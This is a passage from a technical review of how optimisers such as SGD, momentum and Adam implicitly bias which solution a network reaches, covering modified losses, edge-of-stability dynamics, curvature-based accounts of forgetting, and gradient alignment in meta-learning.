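The second term is the same whatever the order of the minibatches, so to first order an epoch of SGD has no noise at all. Order matters only in the $\varepsilon^2$ term. Smith and colleagues average that term over all possible orders. Minibatch $k$ comes before minibatch $j$ half the time, so the double sum becomes half the sum over all pairs with $j \neq k$:

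$$\tfrac12\Big(m^2 H\nabla C - \sum_k H_k\nabla C_k\Big) = \tfrac{m^2}{4}\nabla\|\nabla C\|^2 - \tfrac14\sum_k\nabla\|\nabla C_k\|^2$$

Gradient flow on $C$ for the same length of time, $m\varepsilon$, already produces the first piece. The second piece is left over, and it exists because no minibatch comes before itself. Spread over the epoch, it turns the flow into descent on

$$\tilde{C} = C + \frac{\varepsilon}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla C_k\|^2$$

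The minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\tilde{C} = C + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla C\|^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla C_k - \nabla C\|^2$$

The full-gradient part is Barrett and Dherin's penalty again. The variance part is large where the minibatches disagree about which way to move the weights. If the minibatches are random sets of $B$ examples out of $N$, its average value is

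$$\frac{N-B}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{4B}\,\Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ is the mean squared distance between one example's gradient and the full gradient. For a dataset much larger than a minibatch, the strength of this part depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so doubling both changes nothing. When minibatches are small and the examples varied, the variance part dominates. Smith and colleagues offer this as a reason why people can often raise the learning rate and the batch size together without losing test accuracy, and why this stops working for very large batches, where the full-gradient part takes over.

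The variance part of the modified loss can move the minimum. Suppose there are two minibatches, with losses $\tfrac32(\omega - 1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\omega + 1)^2$. Their average is lowest at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at 0.533. If we run SGD on the two minibatches in a fresh random order each epoch, the weight at the end of an epoch settles at 0.541 on average. The modified loss therefore gives the correct direction of the shift and about four-fifths of its size.

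If some setting of the weights fits every example perfectly, every minibatch gradient is zero there, so sampling noise does not move the minimum. A language model in single-pass training is never near such a fit, so sampling noise should change which weights are best as well as the path training takes to them.

On CIFAR-10, explicitly adding the penalty to the loss recovered most of the accuracy lost by using a small learning rate. However, the formula describes the average over all minibatch orders, and a single run can depart from it. It also omits terms of order $(m\varepsilon)^3$, which requires $m\varepsilon$, the number of minibatches times the learning rate, to be small. Smith and colleagues rightly call this "an extreme approximation". Their CIFAR-10 runs used batches of 32, or about 1,560 minibatches per epoch, and the best learning rate was 1/64, so $m\varepsilon$ was about 24.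 The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports the formula empirically, but far outside the range where its derivation holds.

The requirement that the learning rate times the number of steps in an epoch be small is unrealistic in single-pass training, where one epoch is the entire run. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derived a modified loss for any chosen number of consecutive steps, even two, using the actual minibatches in order. It includes a term that favours alignment between successive gradients. The learning rate times the number of steps still has to be small, but that is a mild condition for two steps. However, the modified loss depends on the weights before the first of these steps, so each group of steps has a different one. Rosca and Deisenroth did not test it on networks.

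### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds old gradients to the current one, each counting $\beta$ times as much as the next newer one. The old gradients come from earlier weights. If we replace each of them with the gradient at the current weights, the error is roughly the Hessian times the distance travelled since, and that distance is a sum of earlier gradients. The error is therefore another multiple of $H\nabla C$, which is again the gradient of a penalty on $\|\nabla C\|^2$. For the full-batch case, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, quote a result that amounts to descent on

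$$C + \frac{\varepsilon(1+\beta)}{4(1-\beta)^2}\|\nabla C\|^2$$

at a learning rate of $\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. With the usual $\beta = 0.9$, training moves about ten times as fast as it would without momentum, and the penalty is 19 times as strong as for plain gradient descent with a learning rate ten times larger.

With minibatches, momentum also increases the variance penalty, but by much less than it increases the penalty on the squared gradient norm. Cattaneo and Shigida calculated the effect of using old gradients separately from the effect of step length. At $\beta = 0.9$, using old gradients adds $45\,\varepsilon\|\nabla C\|^2$ to the gradient norm penalty and about $2.4\,\varepsilon\,\Gamma/B$ to the variance penalty.

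Adam's running averages have separate decay rates, $\beta_1$ for the gradients in the numerator and $\beta_2$ for the squared gradients in the divisor. Old gradients in the numerator have the same effect as in momentum. Old gradients in the divisor have the opposite effect. Where the gradient is shrinking, the older squared gradients are larger, so they make the divisor larger and the step smaller. Cattaneo and colleagues proved that full-batch Adam approximately follows

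$$\tilde{C} = C + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{1+\beta_2}{1-\beta_2}\right)\|\nabla C\|_1$$

with each entry of the gradient of $\tilde{C}$ divided by the size of the corresponding entry of $\nabla C$. The one-norm $\|\nabla C\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. To first order, it gives how fast the loss can rise if every weight may move by the same small amount, so it is a rough measure of sharpness.

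Adam's default settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so the bracket is 19 − 1999 and the extra term is $-990\,\varepsilon\|\nabla C\|_1$. Because this term is negative, Adam is biased against reducing gradient norms, whereas gradient descent is biased towards reducing them. Many language-model developers use $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which gives $-10\,\varepsilon\|\nabla C\|_1$, a bias in the same direction but 99 times weaker. Adam penalises the norm only when $\beta_1$ exceeds $\beta_2$, which is unusual.

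The sign also changes when the gradients become small next to the stability constant in Adam's divisor. Adam then resembles gradient descent with momentum and penalises the squared Euclidean norm, which agrees with the proofs for late training on separable data. For most of a run, the gradients are larger than this constant. In experiments with full-batch Adam on CIFAR-10, settings with a stronger predicted bias against small gradients gave worse test accuracy.

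I would trust the sign here more than the size.

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's divisor averages over roughly a thousand steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move a weight by about 1 in that time, which is a large change for a theory that assumes small steps.

### Batch size and the choice of Adam's settings

The formula for Adam assumes gradients over the full dataset. Cattaneo and Shigida added minibatch noise and found that it pushes the other way. The result depends on how the batch size $B$ compares with the simple noise scale,

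$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\Gamma}{\|\nabla C\|^2}$$

which is the batch size at which the noise in a minibatch gradient is about as large as the gradient itself. After some simplification, Adam's bias is a multiple of the gradient of $\|\nabla C\|_1$, with the coefficient

$$\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-\beta_2} + K(\beta_1,\beta_2)\,\frac{\mathcal{B}}{B}$$

A positive coefficient favours flat regions. The first two terms give the full-batch bias, which is −990 at the default settings. The third term comes from sampling noise, and $K$ grows with $\beta_2$.

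The two effects of $\beta_2$ compete. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, raising $\beta_2$ strengthens the bias towards sharp regions when batches are much larger than $2\mathcal{B}$, and moves the bias towards flat regions when they are much smaller. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the default $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ for small batches, and equal values, such as 0.9 for both, for large ones. If $\beta_2$ stays at 0.999 and $\beta_1$ varies, the preference between high and low $\beta_1$ also reverses, at a batch size of about $\mathcal{B}$. The common language-model choice of $\beta_2 = 0.95$ is close to the large-batch advice, although people adopted it partly because it makes training more stable.

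The coefficient above relies on heavy simplifications. The calculation produces five noise terms, of which Cattaneo and Shigida keep two. They drop two of the others because their coefficients are small, and the third on a heuristic argument that it favours neither sharp nor flat regions. They also replace each weight's noise-to-gradient ratio with one average for the whole network. They claim to predict only the direction of the effect and the rough batch size where it reverses.

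In their first experiment, they trained a small Transformer (the usual language-model architecture) on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, for enough epochs to overfit. They kept $\beta_1$ at 0.9, varied $\beta_2$, and recorded the best validation result for each batch size at three learning rates. With small batches, a larger $\beta_2$ mostly improved the validation result. As the batches grew, the effect reversed, but more gradually than the theory predicts.

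The second experiment was closer to real pretraining. It used a model with the Llama 3 architecture and 280 million weights, trained with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens of web text with no repeated data. The experiment compared one small and one large batch size at the same total number of tokens, with sharpness measured on 1,024 held-out sequences. Increasing $\beta_2$ again changed sharpness in opposite directions at the two batch sizes.

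This is useful evidence that the optimiser's settings affect sharpness in single-pass training, where there is no overfitting to prevent. But changing $\beta_2$ can also change the final loss, and Cattaneo and Shigida did not match the models on loss before comparing them. They cite other work linking sharpness to forgetting, but did not test that link themselves, because they did not train their models on later data.

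### Label noise and long training

Once the loss is close to its minimum, noise can keep moving the weights along the set of solutions for a very long time. The analyses above cover a number of training steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, but this drift takes a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. It is easiest to study with label noise, where the experimenter adds a fresh random error to the target at every step. The noise keeps the weights jittering indefinitely around the valley of low loss, and on average this pushes them towards places where the valley is wider.

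For SGD, earlier proofs showed that this drift reduces the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures $H_{jj}$ along the individual weights. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that Adam reduces a different quantity:

$$\text{SGD: } \sum_j H_{jj} \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } \sum_j \sqrt{H_{jj}}$$

The square root comes from Adam's divisor. Under label noise, the variance of each weight's gradient is proportional to its curvature $H_{jj}$, so the weight's divisor is proportional to $\sqrt{H_{jj}}$. Dividing by it turns the drift that would reduce $H_{jj}$ into $\nabla H_{jj}/\sqrt{H_{jj}}$, which equals $2\nabla\sqrt{H_{jj}}$.

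Suppose that one solution has curvatures of 3 and 0 along its two weights, and another has 1.5 and 1. SGD is biased towards the second because its curvatures have the smaller sum (2.5 against 3). Adam is biased towards the first because the square roots of its curvatures have the smaller sum (1.73 against 2.22). Adam can therefore favour a solution with a large curvature along one weight if the others have none.

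Whether that is an advantage depends on the problem. Li and colleagues tested a regression in which only 50 of 10,000 coefficients were non-zero, using a model that builds each coefficient from squared weights. In this model, low curvature in most weights means most coefficients are zero. Adam's test error dropped suddenly to near zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell gradually as they added data. They then changed the power in Adam's divisor from one half to values between 0.01 and 0.9. A power of zero would give SGD with momentum. Even a small positive power produced the sudden drop, which is good evidence that the divisor causes it.

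A second test involved recovering a low-rank matrix from a product of two or five matrices. Adam and SGD reached similar training errors. Adam again ended with a smaller sum of square roots, but its trace and test error were higher. Unlike a small sum of square roots, a small trace favours low rank in this problem.

This result and the finding that Adam works against flatness describe different conditions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Cattaneo and colleagues studied full-batch training, while Li and colleagues studied noisy training near a minimum over a longer period. In the limit that Li and colleagues analyse, $\beta_1$ has no effect on the bias. They also assume that $1 - \beta_2$ shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and they leave out weight decay. Fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset gets closer to a minimum than single-pass pretraining does, but it may be too short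 for their result to apply, because the result concerns training over about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is a hundred million at a learning rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001.

### Training at the edge of stability

Gradient descent on the one-weight bowl diverged when the curvature exceeded $2/\varepsilon$. In a network, the corresponding quantity is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sharpness is usually defined as this eigenvalue. In practice, it usually reaches or exceeds $2/\varepsilon$ at some point in training, although traditional theory assumes that it stays below this value.

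Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) show a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, which makes the threshold 200. Sharpness rose, a common tendency that nobody has explained, and reached 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew and the loss went up, as in the bowl. But then sharpness fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle started again. For the rest of training, in a regime called the edge of stability, sharpness hovered around the threshold while the loss fell over the long run.

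A bowl can't show the recovery because its curvature is the same everywhere. Let $\bar\omega$ be the centre of the swings, $u$ their direction, $x$ the current displacement and $S$ the sharpness. One more term in the expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla C(\bar\omega + xu) \approx \nabla C(\bar\omega) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$, so it causes the swinging but averages to zero over time. The last term depends on $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the sharpness. Larger swings reduce sharpness faster, until it is too low to sustain them.

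Cohen and colleagues average over the swings and get an equation for their centre, the central flow:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\varepsilon\left[\nabla C + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle\nabla S, -\nabla C\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

In the central flow, $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the swings. Its value comes from requiring that sharpness stay at $2/\varepsilon$, not from an expansion in small steps. While sharpness is below that threshold, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow. Once the threshold is reached, the $\sigma^2$ term removes the part of the gradient that would raise sharpness further. A more general version handles weights that swing along several directions at once. On a range of architectures, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, while gradient flow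 drifted away.

They also tried Barrett and Dherin's modified flow on the same kind of problem. It approximated gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did while training was stable, but it failed at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. For full-batch gradient descent, the $\varepsilon/4$ penalty is therefore probably minor compared with the limit on sharpness. A higher learning rate speeds up training and lowers this limit. In the two-factor model, a learning rate of 0.5 sets the limit at 4. Gradient flow ended at a sharpness of 4.47, which is too high for gradient descent to have settled there with that learning rate.

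In the central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the optimiser's oscillations steer training towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. This is the opposite of the small-step result for Adam. A claim that Adam tends towards sharp or flat solutions is therefore incomplete without the step size, the batch size and the stage of training.

The swings also make it harder to compare runs at equal loss. With one swinging direction, the average measured loss is the loss at the centre of the swings plus $\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. Two runs can therefore show the same training loss when the losses at their centres differ. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training largely removes the added loss, so comparisons between optimisers are safer after that.

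The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the evidence for it is that it closely matches real training runs numerically. The match gets worse at very large learning rates, and sudden spikes in the loss can disrupt it. These errors are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. Other researchers have seen similar behaviour with minibatches, but deriving a central flow for stochastic training is still an open problem. Both limitations are relevant to language models, which are trained on minibatches with cross-entropy.

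## How gradients and curvature decide a model's response to new data

Finite steps and minibatches favour solutions with particular gradients and curvature. This affects learning from later data only if those properties change what further training does to the model. The inner product of two examples' gradients approximately predicts how a training step on one changes the loss on the other, and the curvature of the old loss approximately predicts how much later training will raise that loss.

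### Transfer between examples

Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the loss on examples $a$ and $b$ at the current weights. A step of SGD on $a$ moves the weights by $-\varepsilon g_a$. If the step is small, the loss on $b$ changes by

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\varepsilon\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

If examples $a$ and $b$ have loss gradients $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (0.8, 0.6)$, then to first order a gradient step on $a$ alone, with step size $\varepsilon = 0.1$, lowers the loss on $b$ by $\varepsilon\, g_a \cdot g_b = 0.08$. If $g_b$ were $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the loss on $b$ would rise by 0.08, and if it were $(0, 1)$, the loss would not change to first order. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines transfer as a positive inner product $g_a \cdot g_b$ and interference as a negative one. It proposes rewarding large inner products during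 training, so that examples share weights where their gradients agree and use separate weights where they conflict.

The inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Doubling both gradients quadruples the transfer without changing the angle.

In the two-weight model, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so no optimiser can change the angle between two gradients except by reversing one of them. In a network with hidden layers, training can change this angle.

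For optimisers other than SGD, the update $u$ is not the gradient. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the general first-order change in the loss on $b$ as $-\varepsilon\, g_b \cdot u$. Replacing the gradient with $u$ can reverse the predicted effect. If $g_a = (1, 0.1)$, $g_b = (0.2, -1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a step of SGD on $a$ lowers the loss on $b$ by 0.01. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, moves both weights by the same amount and raises the loss on $b$ by 0.08. Two examples with aligned gradients can therefore interfere when later training uses Adam.

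### Forgetting near a minimum

If the model already fits the old data perfectly, the old gradient is zero and the transfer formula predicts no change. The two-weight model nevertheless forgot from just such a starting point. Predicting this takes the next term of the expansion. For a total weight change $\Delta$ and the Hessian $H$ of the old loss,

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

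Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive this by assuming that training on the old task has converged and that the old loss is roughly quadratic over the distance the weights move. They acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large moves. It is exact in the two-weight model, where moving from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5) gives 0.125, half the square of the 0.5 error on the old example.

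The formula applies whichever optimiser produced $\Delta$, so *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) can use it to compare ordinary fine-tuning with methods that estimate the gradient from loss values alone.

Take two solutions whose Hessians are diagonal, with curvatures of 100 and 1 in one case and 10 and 1 in the other. Three weight changes of equal length then cause this much forgetting:

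| Weight change | Curvatures 100 and 1 | Curvatures 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.505 | 0.055 |
| Along the sharp axis only | 1 | 0.1 |
| Along the flat axis only | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The flatter solution forgets much less in the first two rows and no less in the third. Sharpness, the largest curvature, gives only an upper limit on forgetting, $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$. Forgetting reaches that limit only when the weights move along the sharpest direction. For the move in the two-weight model, the limit is 1.25, ten times the actual forgetting.

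Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this limit is usually loose in a large network, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. By this argument, the sum of all the curvatures should predict forgetting better than the largest one does, but fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction.

*MixSD* (2026) shows how much the direction of a weight change can matter. It taught invented facts to Qwen3 language models, using either fixed answers or answers the model wrote after seeing the fact in its prompt. The 4-billion-weight model learned at least 99% of the facts both ways. Its average score on five general benchmarks fell from 82.6% to 43.2% with the fixed answers, but only to 76.4% with its own. Across such runs, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. The size weighted by Fisher information, a stand-in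 for curvature computed from squared gradients, predicted it far better. In this experiment, the direction depended on the training text, not on the choice of optimiser.

Sharpness can still be a useful predictor. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024), language models forgot a fine-tuning task less if training on it had ended in a flatter minimum, and a linear fit accounted for 85% of the variance. But the tasks also differed in content, so flatness may not have been the cause.

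### Distance, curvature and the old gradient

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two factors by writing forgetting as $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2\kappa$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights during fine-tuning and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. Lowering $\kappa$ can increase $\|\Delta\|$. If the inputs of the two-weight model are made a tenth as large and the weights ten times as large, all the outputs stay the same and the curvature is a hundred times lower. But the weights then have to move ten times as far to fit the later example, so forgetting is again 0.125. Lower curvature reduces forgetting only if the weights don't have to move correspondingly further to fit the new data.

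Watts and colleagues deal with this by comparing models at equal fine-tuning loss, and their flatter models still forgot less. They also point out that nobody knows during pretraining which direction fine-tuning will take, so the best option is to lower curvature in general and hope that this lowers it in the directions fine-tuning takes.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues separates the first phase of training from the second. They trained networks on two versions of MNIST with the pixels in different orders, choosing for each phase either settings meant to find flat minima ("stable") or ordinary ones ("plastic"). Forgetting, on the paper's scale, was:

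| First task | Second task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 |

The settings for the first task mattered more than those for the second, as one would expect if the first solution's curvature has a large effect. This is fairly good evidence that solutions from different training settings respond differently to later data. It is weaker evidence about implicit bias, because the settings included dropout, an explicit regulariser that randomly switches off units during training.

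Most uses of the forgetting formula also drop the old gradient. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) drops it on the grounds that pretraining ends near a local minimum. That is reasonable for the average pretraining loss, but the loss on one part of the data can still have a nonzero gradient there. The two minibatch losses from the previous section, $\tfrac32(\omega - 1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\omega + 1)^2$, have gradients of −1.5 and 1.5 at the minimum of their average. A further step on the first with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the second by about 0.24, and the transfer formula predicts nearly all of that increase. A capability that depends on a small part of the pretraining text could suffer in the same way. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the condition to the specific capability, stating that curvature tends to dominate once the base model is already at a local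 optimum for that capability.

### Training a model to learn quickly

Meta-learning means training a model so that it learns new tasks quickly. In MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, each task is a small learning problem such as recognising new kinds of object from a few pictures. The algorithm takes a gradient step on some of a task's examples, $A$, and measures the loss of the adapted weights on other examples, $B$. It then changes the weights from which the step began so as to lower that loss on average over many tasks. With $\alpha$ as the size of the inner step, the objective is

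$$\min_\theta\ \sum_\tau L_{\tau,B}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_{\tau,A}(\theta)\big) \;\approx\; \min_\theta\ \sum_\tau \big(L_{\tau,B} - \alpha\, g_{\tau,A}\cdot g_{\tau,B}\big)$$

The approximation on the right is the transfer formula. MAML therefore favours weights with low loss and a large inner product between gradients from the same task. If $A$ and $B$ are independent samples of the task, the average of this inner product is the squared length of the task's full gradient, so MAML also favours weights where each task's loss is steep. Finn and colleagues describe this as making the losses of new tasks sensitive to the weights.

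Computing the exact gradient of this objective requires differentiating through the inner step, which brings in second derivatives. First-order MAML leaves them out. Reptile, from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018), is simpler still. It picks a task, runs $k$ ordinary SGD steps on it, moves the starting weights part of the way toward the resulting weights, and repeats with another task.

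Nichol and colleagues illustrate the effect with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all the waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained to predict them jointly would learn to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first. But after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it reproduces that wave closely, even away from the ten points. Many weight settings make the network output zero, and Reptile finds one from which the network learns quickly.

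In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) did something similar with Llama 3.2 1B, a language model of about a billion weights. They trained it so that one gradient step on a passage would have the same effect as putting the passage in the prompt. On questions about short passages, accuracy after one step rose from 47.3% to 58.6% when meta-training used the correct answers, compared with 87.7% for prompting. On predicting the continuation of Wikipedia text, it rose from 29.1% to 37.2%, compared with 43.0% for prompting. Meta-training restricted to rank-one weight changes worked equally well. A small change to a language model's weights can thus alter what it learns from a single step, but these experiments trained for that change explicitly, which ordinary training does not do.

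### Why several steps in a row involve inner products

Reptile never computes an inner product of gradients, yet Nichol and colleagues found one in its updates. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two minibatch losses at the starting weights, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the Hessians. The first step moves the weights by $-\alpha g_1$. By the time of the second step, the gradient of the second loss has therefore changed to

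$$g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1 + \dots$$

The total movement over the two steps is $-\alpha(g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1$. If either minibatch is equally likely to come first, the average of the last term is

$$\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

This term points in the direction that increases the inner product between gradients from different minibatches of the same task. With $k$ inner steps, there is one such term for every pair of steps. Relative to the ordinary gradient term, its strength in MAML is $2(k-1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate. It is half as strong in first-order MAML and a quarter as strong in Reptile. These results come from a Taylor expansion that holds only when $\alpha k$ is small.

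The pairs in Reptile come from the same task, so it does not favour agreement between tasks. *Sequential Reptile* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) changed this by drawing the inner steps from all tasks in random order. The tasks were the same problem in different languages. During ordinary joint fine-tuning of a multilingual model, the cosine similarity between the gradients for different languages gradually fell. With the new method it stayed higher, and the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for question answering in nine languages rose from 76.5 to 78.5.

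### From low variance to alignment

Ordinary SGD also takes one minibatch step after another, so it might do some meta-learning unintentionally. The argument starts from the modified loss of Smith and colleagues, which penalises the variance of minibatch gradients. If low variance means aligned gradients, SGD should favour weights at which learning one example helps with others. In *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning*, Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021) write that a small variance "corresponds to" alignment. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) offer the same argument as a possible explanation of implicit meta-learning.

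But gradients can have low variance simply because they are small. Take two minibatches with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The penalty in the modified loss is $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{8}$ times the sum of their squared lengths:

| Minibatch gradients | Cosine similarity | Full penalty | Variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| Aligned: both (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.0125 | 0 |
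| Halved: (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.00625 | 0.003125 |

Halving the gradients lowers the full penalty more than aligning them does, even though it leaves them perpendicular. If the penalty includes only the variance part, aligning them lowers it more, but halving them still removes three-quarters of it. In the linear two-weight model, training can't change the angle between the gradients, so it can lower the penalty only by shrinking the errors.

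An identity gives the exact condition. For $m$ minibatches with mean gradient $\bar g$ and variance $V$ (the mean squared distance from $\bar g$), the average inner product between different minibatches is

$$\|\bar g\|^2 - \frac{V}{m-1}$$

Lowering the variance raises the average inner product if the full gradient keeps its length. Krasheninnikov and colleagues state a similar condition, that the individual gradients keep their lengths. Neither condition holds in training, since gradients usually shrink as the model fits its data. At a minimum of the average loss, the full gradient $\bar g$ is zero, so the average inner product can't be positive. Low variance there means less conflict between minibatches, which may well reduce interference, but it doesn't mean that their gradients align.

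*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) distinguishes low gradient variance from flatness and small norm. Low gradient variance should also be distinguished from alignment. Momentum doesn't change this, because the penalties that Cattaneo and Shigida derive for it also fall when the gradients shrink.

### What SGD adds depends on the baseline

The expansion for two SGD steps does contain a term that raises the inner product, whatever happens to the variance. But other ways of covering the same distance contain it as well. Gradient flow on the average loss for a time $2\varepsilon$ moves the weights by

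$$-\varepsilon(g_1+g_2) + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2) + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\nabla\big(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2\big)$$

up to terms of order $\varepsilon^3$. The inner-product term is the same as in SGD. Gradient flow also has a term that raises the gradients' lengths, which SGD lacks, and the penalty found by Smith and colleagues is exactly this difference.

The table compares four methods. The middle columns give the coefficients of $\varepsilon^2\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$ and of $\varepsilon^2$ times the gradient of the summed squared lengths of $g_1$ and $g_2$. The last column again uses the losses $\tfrac32(\omega - 1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\omega + 1)^2$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a starting weight of 3, where $g_1\cdot g_2 = 24$.

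| Method | Inner-product term | Length term | Inner product afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step of $2\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Two full-batch steps of $\varepsilon$ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 10.2 |
| Two minibatch steps of $\varepsilon$ (SGD) | 1/2 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Gradient flow for time $2\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 11.2 |

Compared with one large step, SGD adds only a push towards a higher inner product between gradients, whereas compared with gradient flow it only makes the gradients shorter. Dandi and colleagues compare SGD with the same number of full-batch steps, which is a sensible baseline for someone deciding whether to use larger batches. This comparison leaves half of the inner-product term and a term that shortens the gradients. It doesn't follow that SGD makes gradients more aligned than they were before. In the example, SGD left the two gradients closer together than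 two full-batch steps did (3.27 and 3.09, against 3.3 and 3.1), but their inner product was slightly lower because both gradients were smaller.

The inner product fell by more than half with every method. Ordinary descent on the loss has an effect of order $\varepsilon$, while all the terms in the table are of order $\varepsilon^2$. Lee and colleagues saw similarity between languages fall, which would make sense if the larger effect usually outweighs the smaller ones.

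The gradient-flow baseline also shows how Reptile differs from ordinary training. On a single task, Reptile with an outer step of 1 is SGD. With ten inner steps, its inner-product term is 45 units, slightly less than the 50 for gradient flow over the same distance. With an outer step of 0.1, Reptile moves a tenth as far and its term shrinks to a tenth, or 4.5 units. Over that shorter distance, the term for gradient flow shrinks to a hundredth, or 0.5 units. Reptile's push towards larger inner products, relative to gradient flow, therefore comes from moving only part of the way to the endpoint of each run of inner steps.

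The link from SGD's variance penalty to MAML is therefore weak as a general argument. Relative to gradient flow, SGD even penalises steep losses, which MAML rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the gradient alignment that their hypothesis predicts, but they say it is unclear whether SGD's implicit bias produced it. They also trained mostly with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that the formula for plain SGD does not directly cover. Alignment could instead arise from ordinary descent on data in which some examples help to predict others. Engineers can also build it into the optimiser, as *Nexus* (2026) does for pretraining.

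## Experiments on image networks that strengthen, weaken or remove the bias

The penalty in SGD's modified loss has an explicit formula, so researchers can add it to the loss directly and see what changes. They can also train without minibatches, which produce most of the penalty, or search for weights that fit the data without using gradients. Since about 2020 they have done all three with small image networks. These experiments test whether the optimiser affects which solution a network reaches, but not how that solution responds to later data.

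### Adding the penalty by hand

SGD's implicit penalty gets stronger as the learning rate rises. If this is why large learning rates often give better test accuracy, a network trained with a small learning rate should catch up once the penalty is in its loss. Smith and colleagues tried this in 2021 on CIFAR-10, using a ten-layer Wide-ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers). They minimised

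$$C + \frac{\lambda}{4m}\sum_k\|\nabla C_k\|^2$$

at a learning rate of $2^{-9}$ for 6,400 epochs, with a range of values for $\lambda$. For comparison, they trained the same network without the extra term at a range of learning rates.

In both series, test accuracy rose and then fell. The best penalty strength and the best learning rate were both $2^{-6}$. The formula predicts this match, because $\lambda$ takes the place that the learning rate has in the modified loss. The match is only approximate, since the settings were powers of two.

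Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. With $\lambda = 2^{-6}$, a learning rate of $2^{-8}$ was best for both. Large steps no longer gave an extra benefit on new images, apparently because the penalty already provided it.

Smith and colleagues scored each setting by the highest test accuracy reached at any point in a run, averaged over the best five of seven runs. This slightly inflates every score but probably favours neither series.

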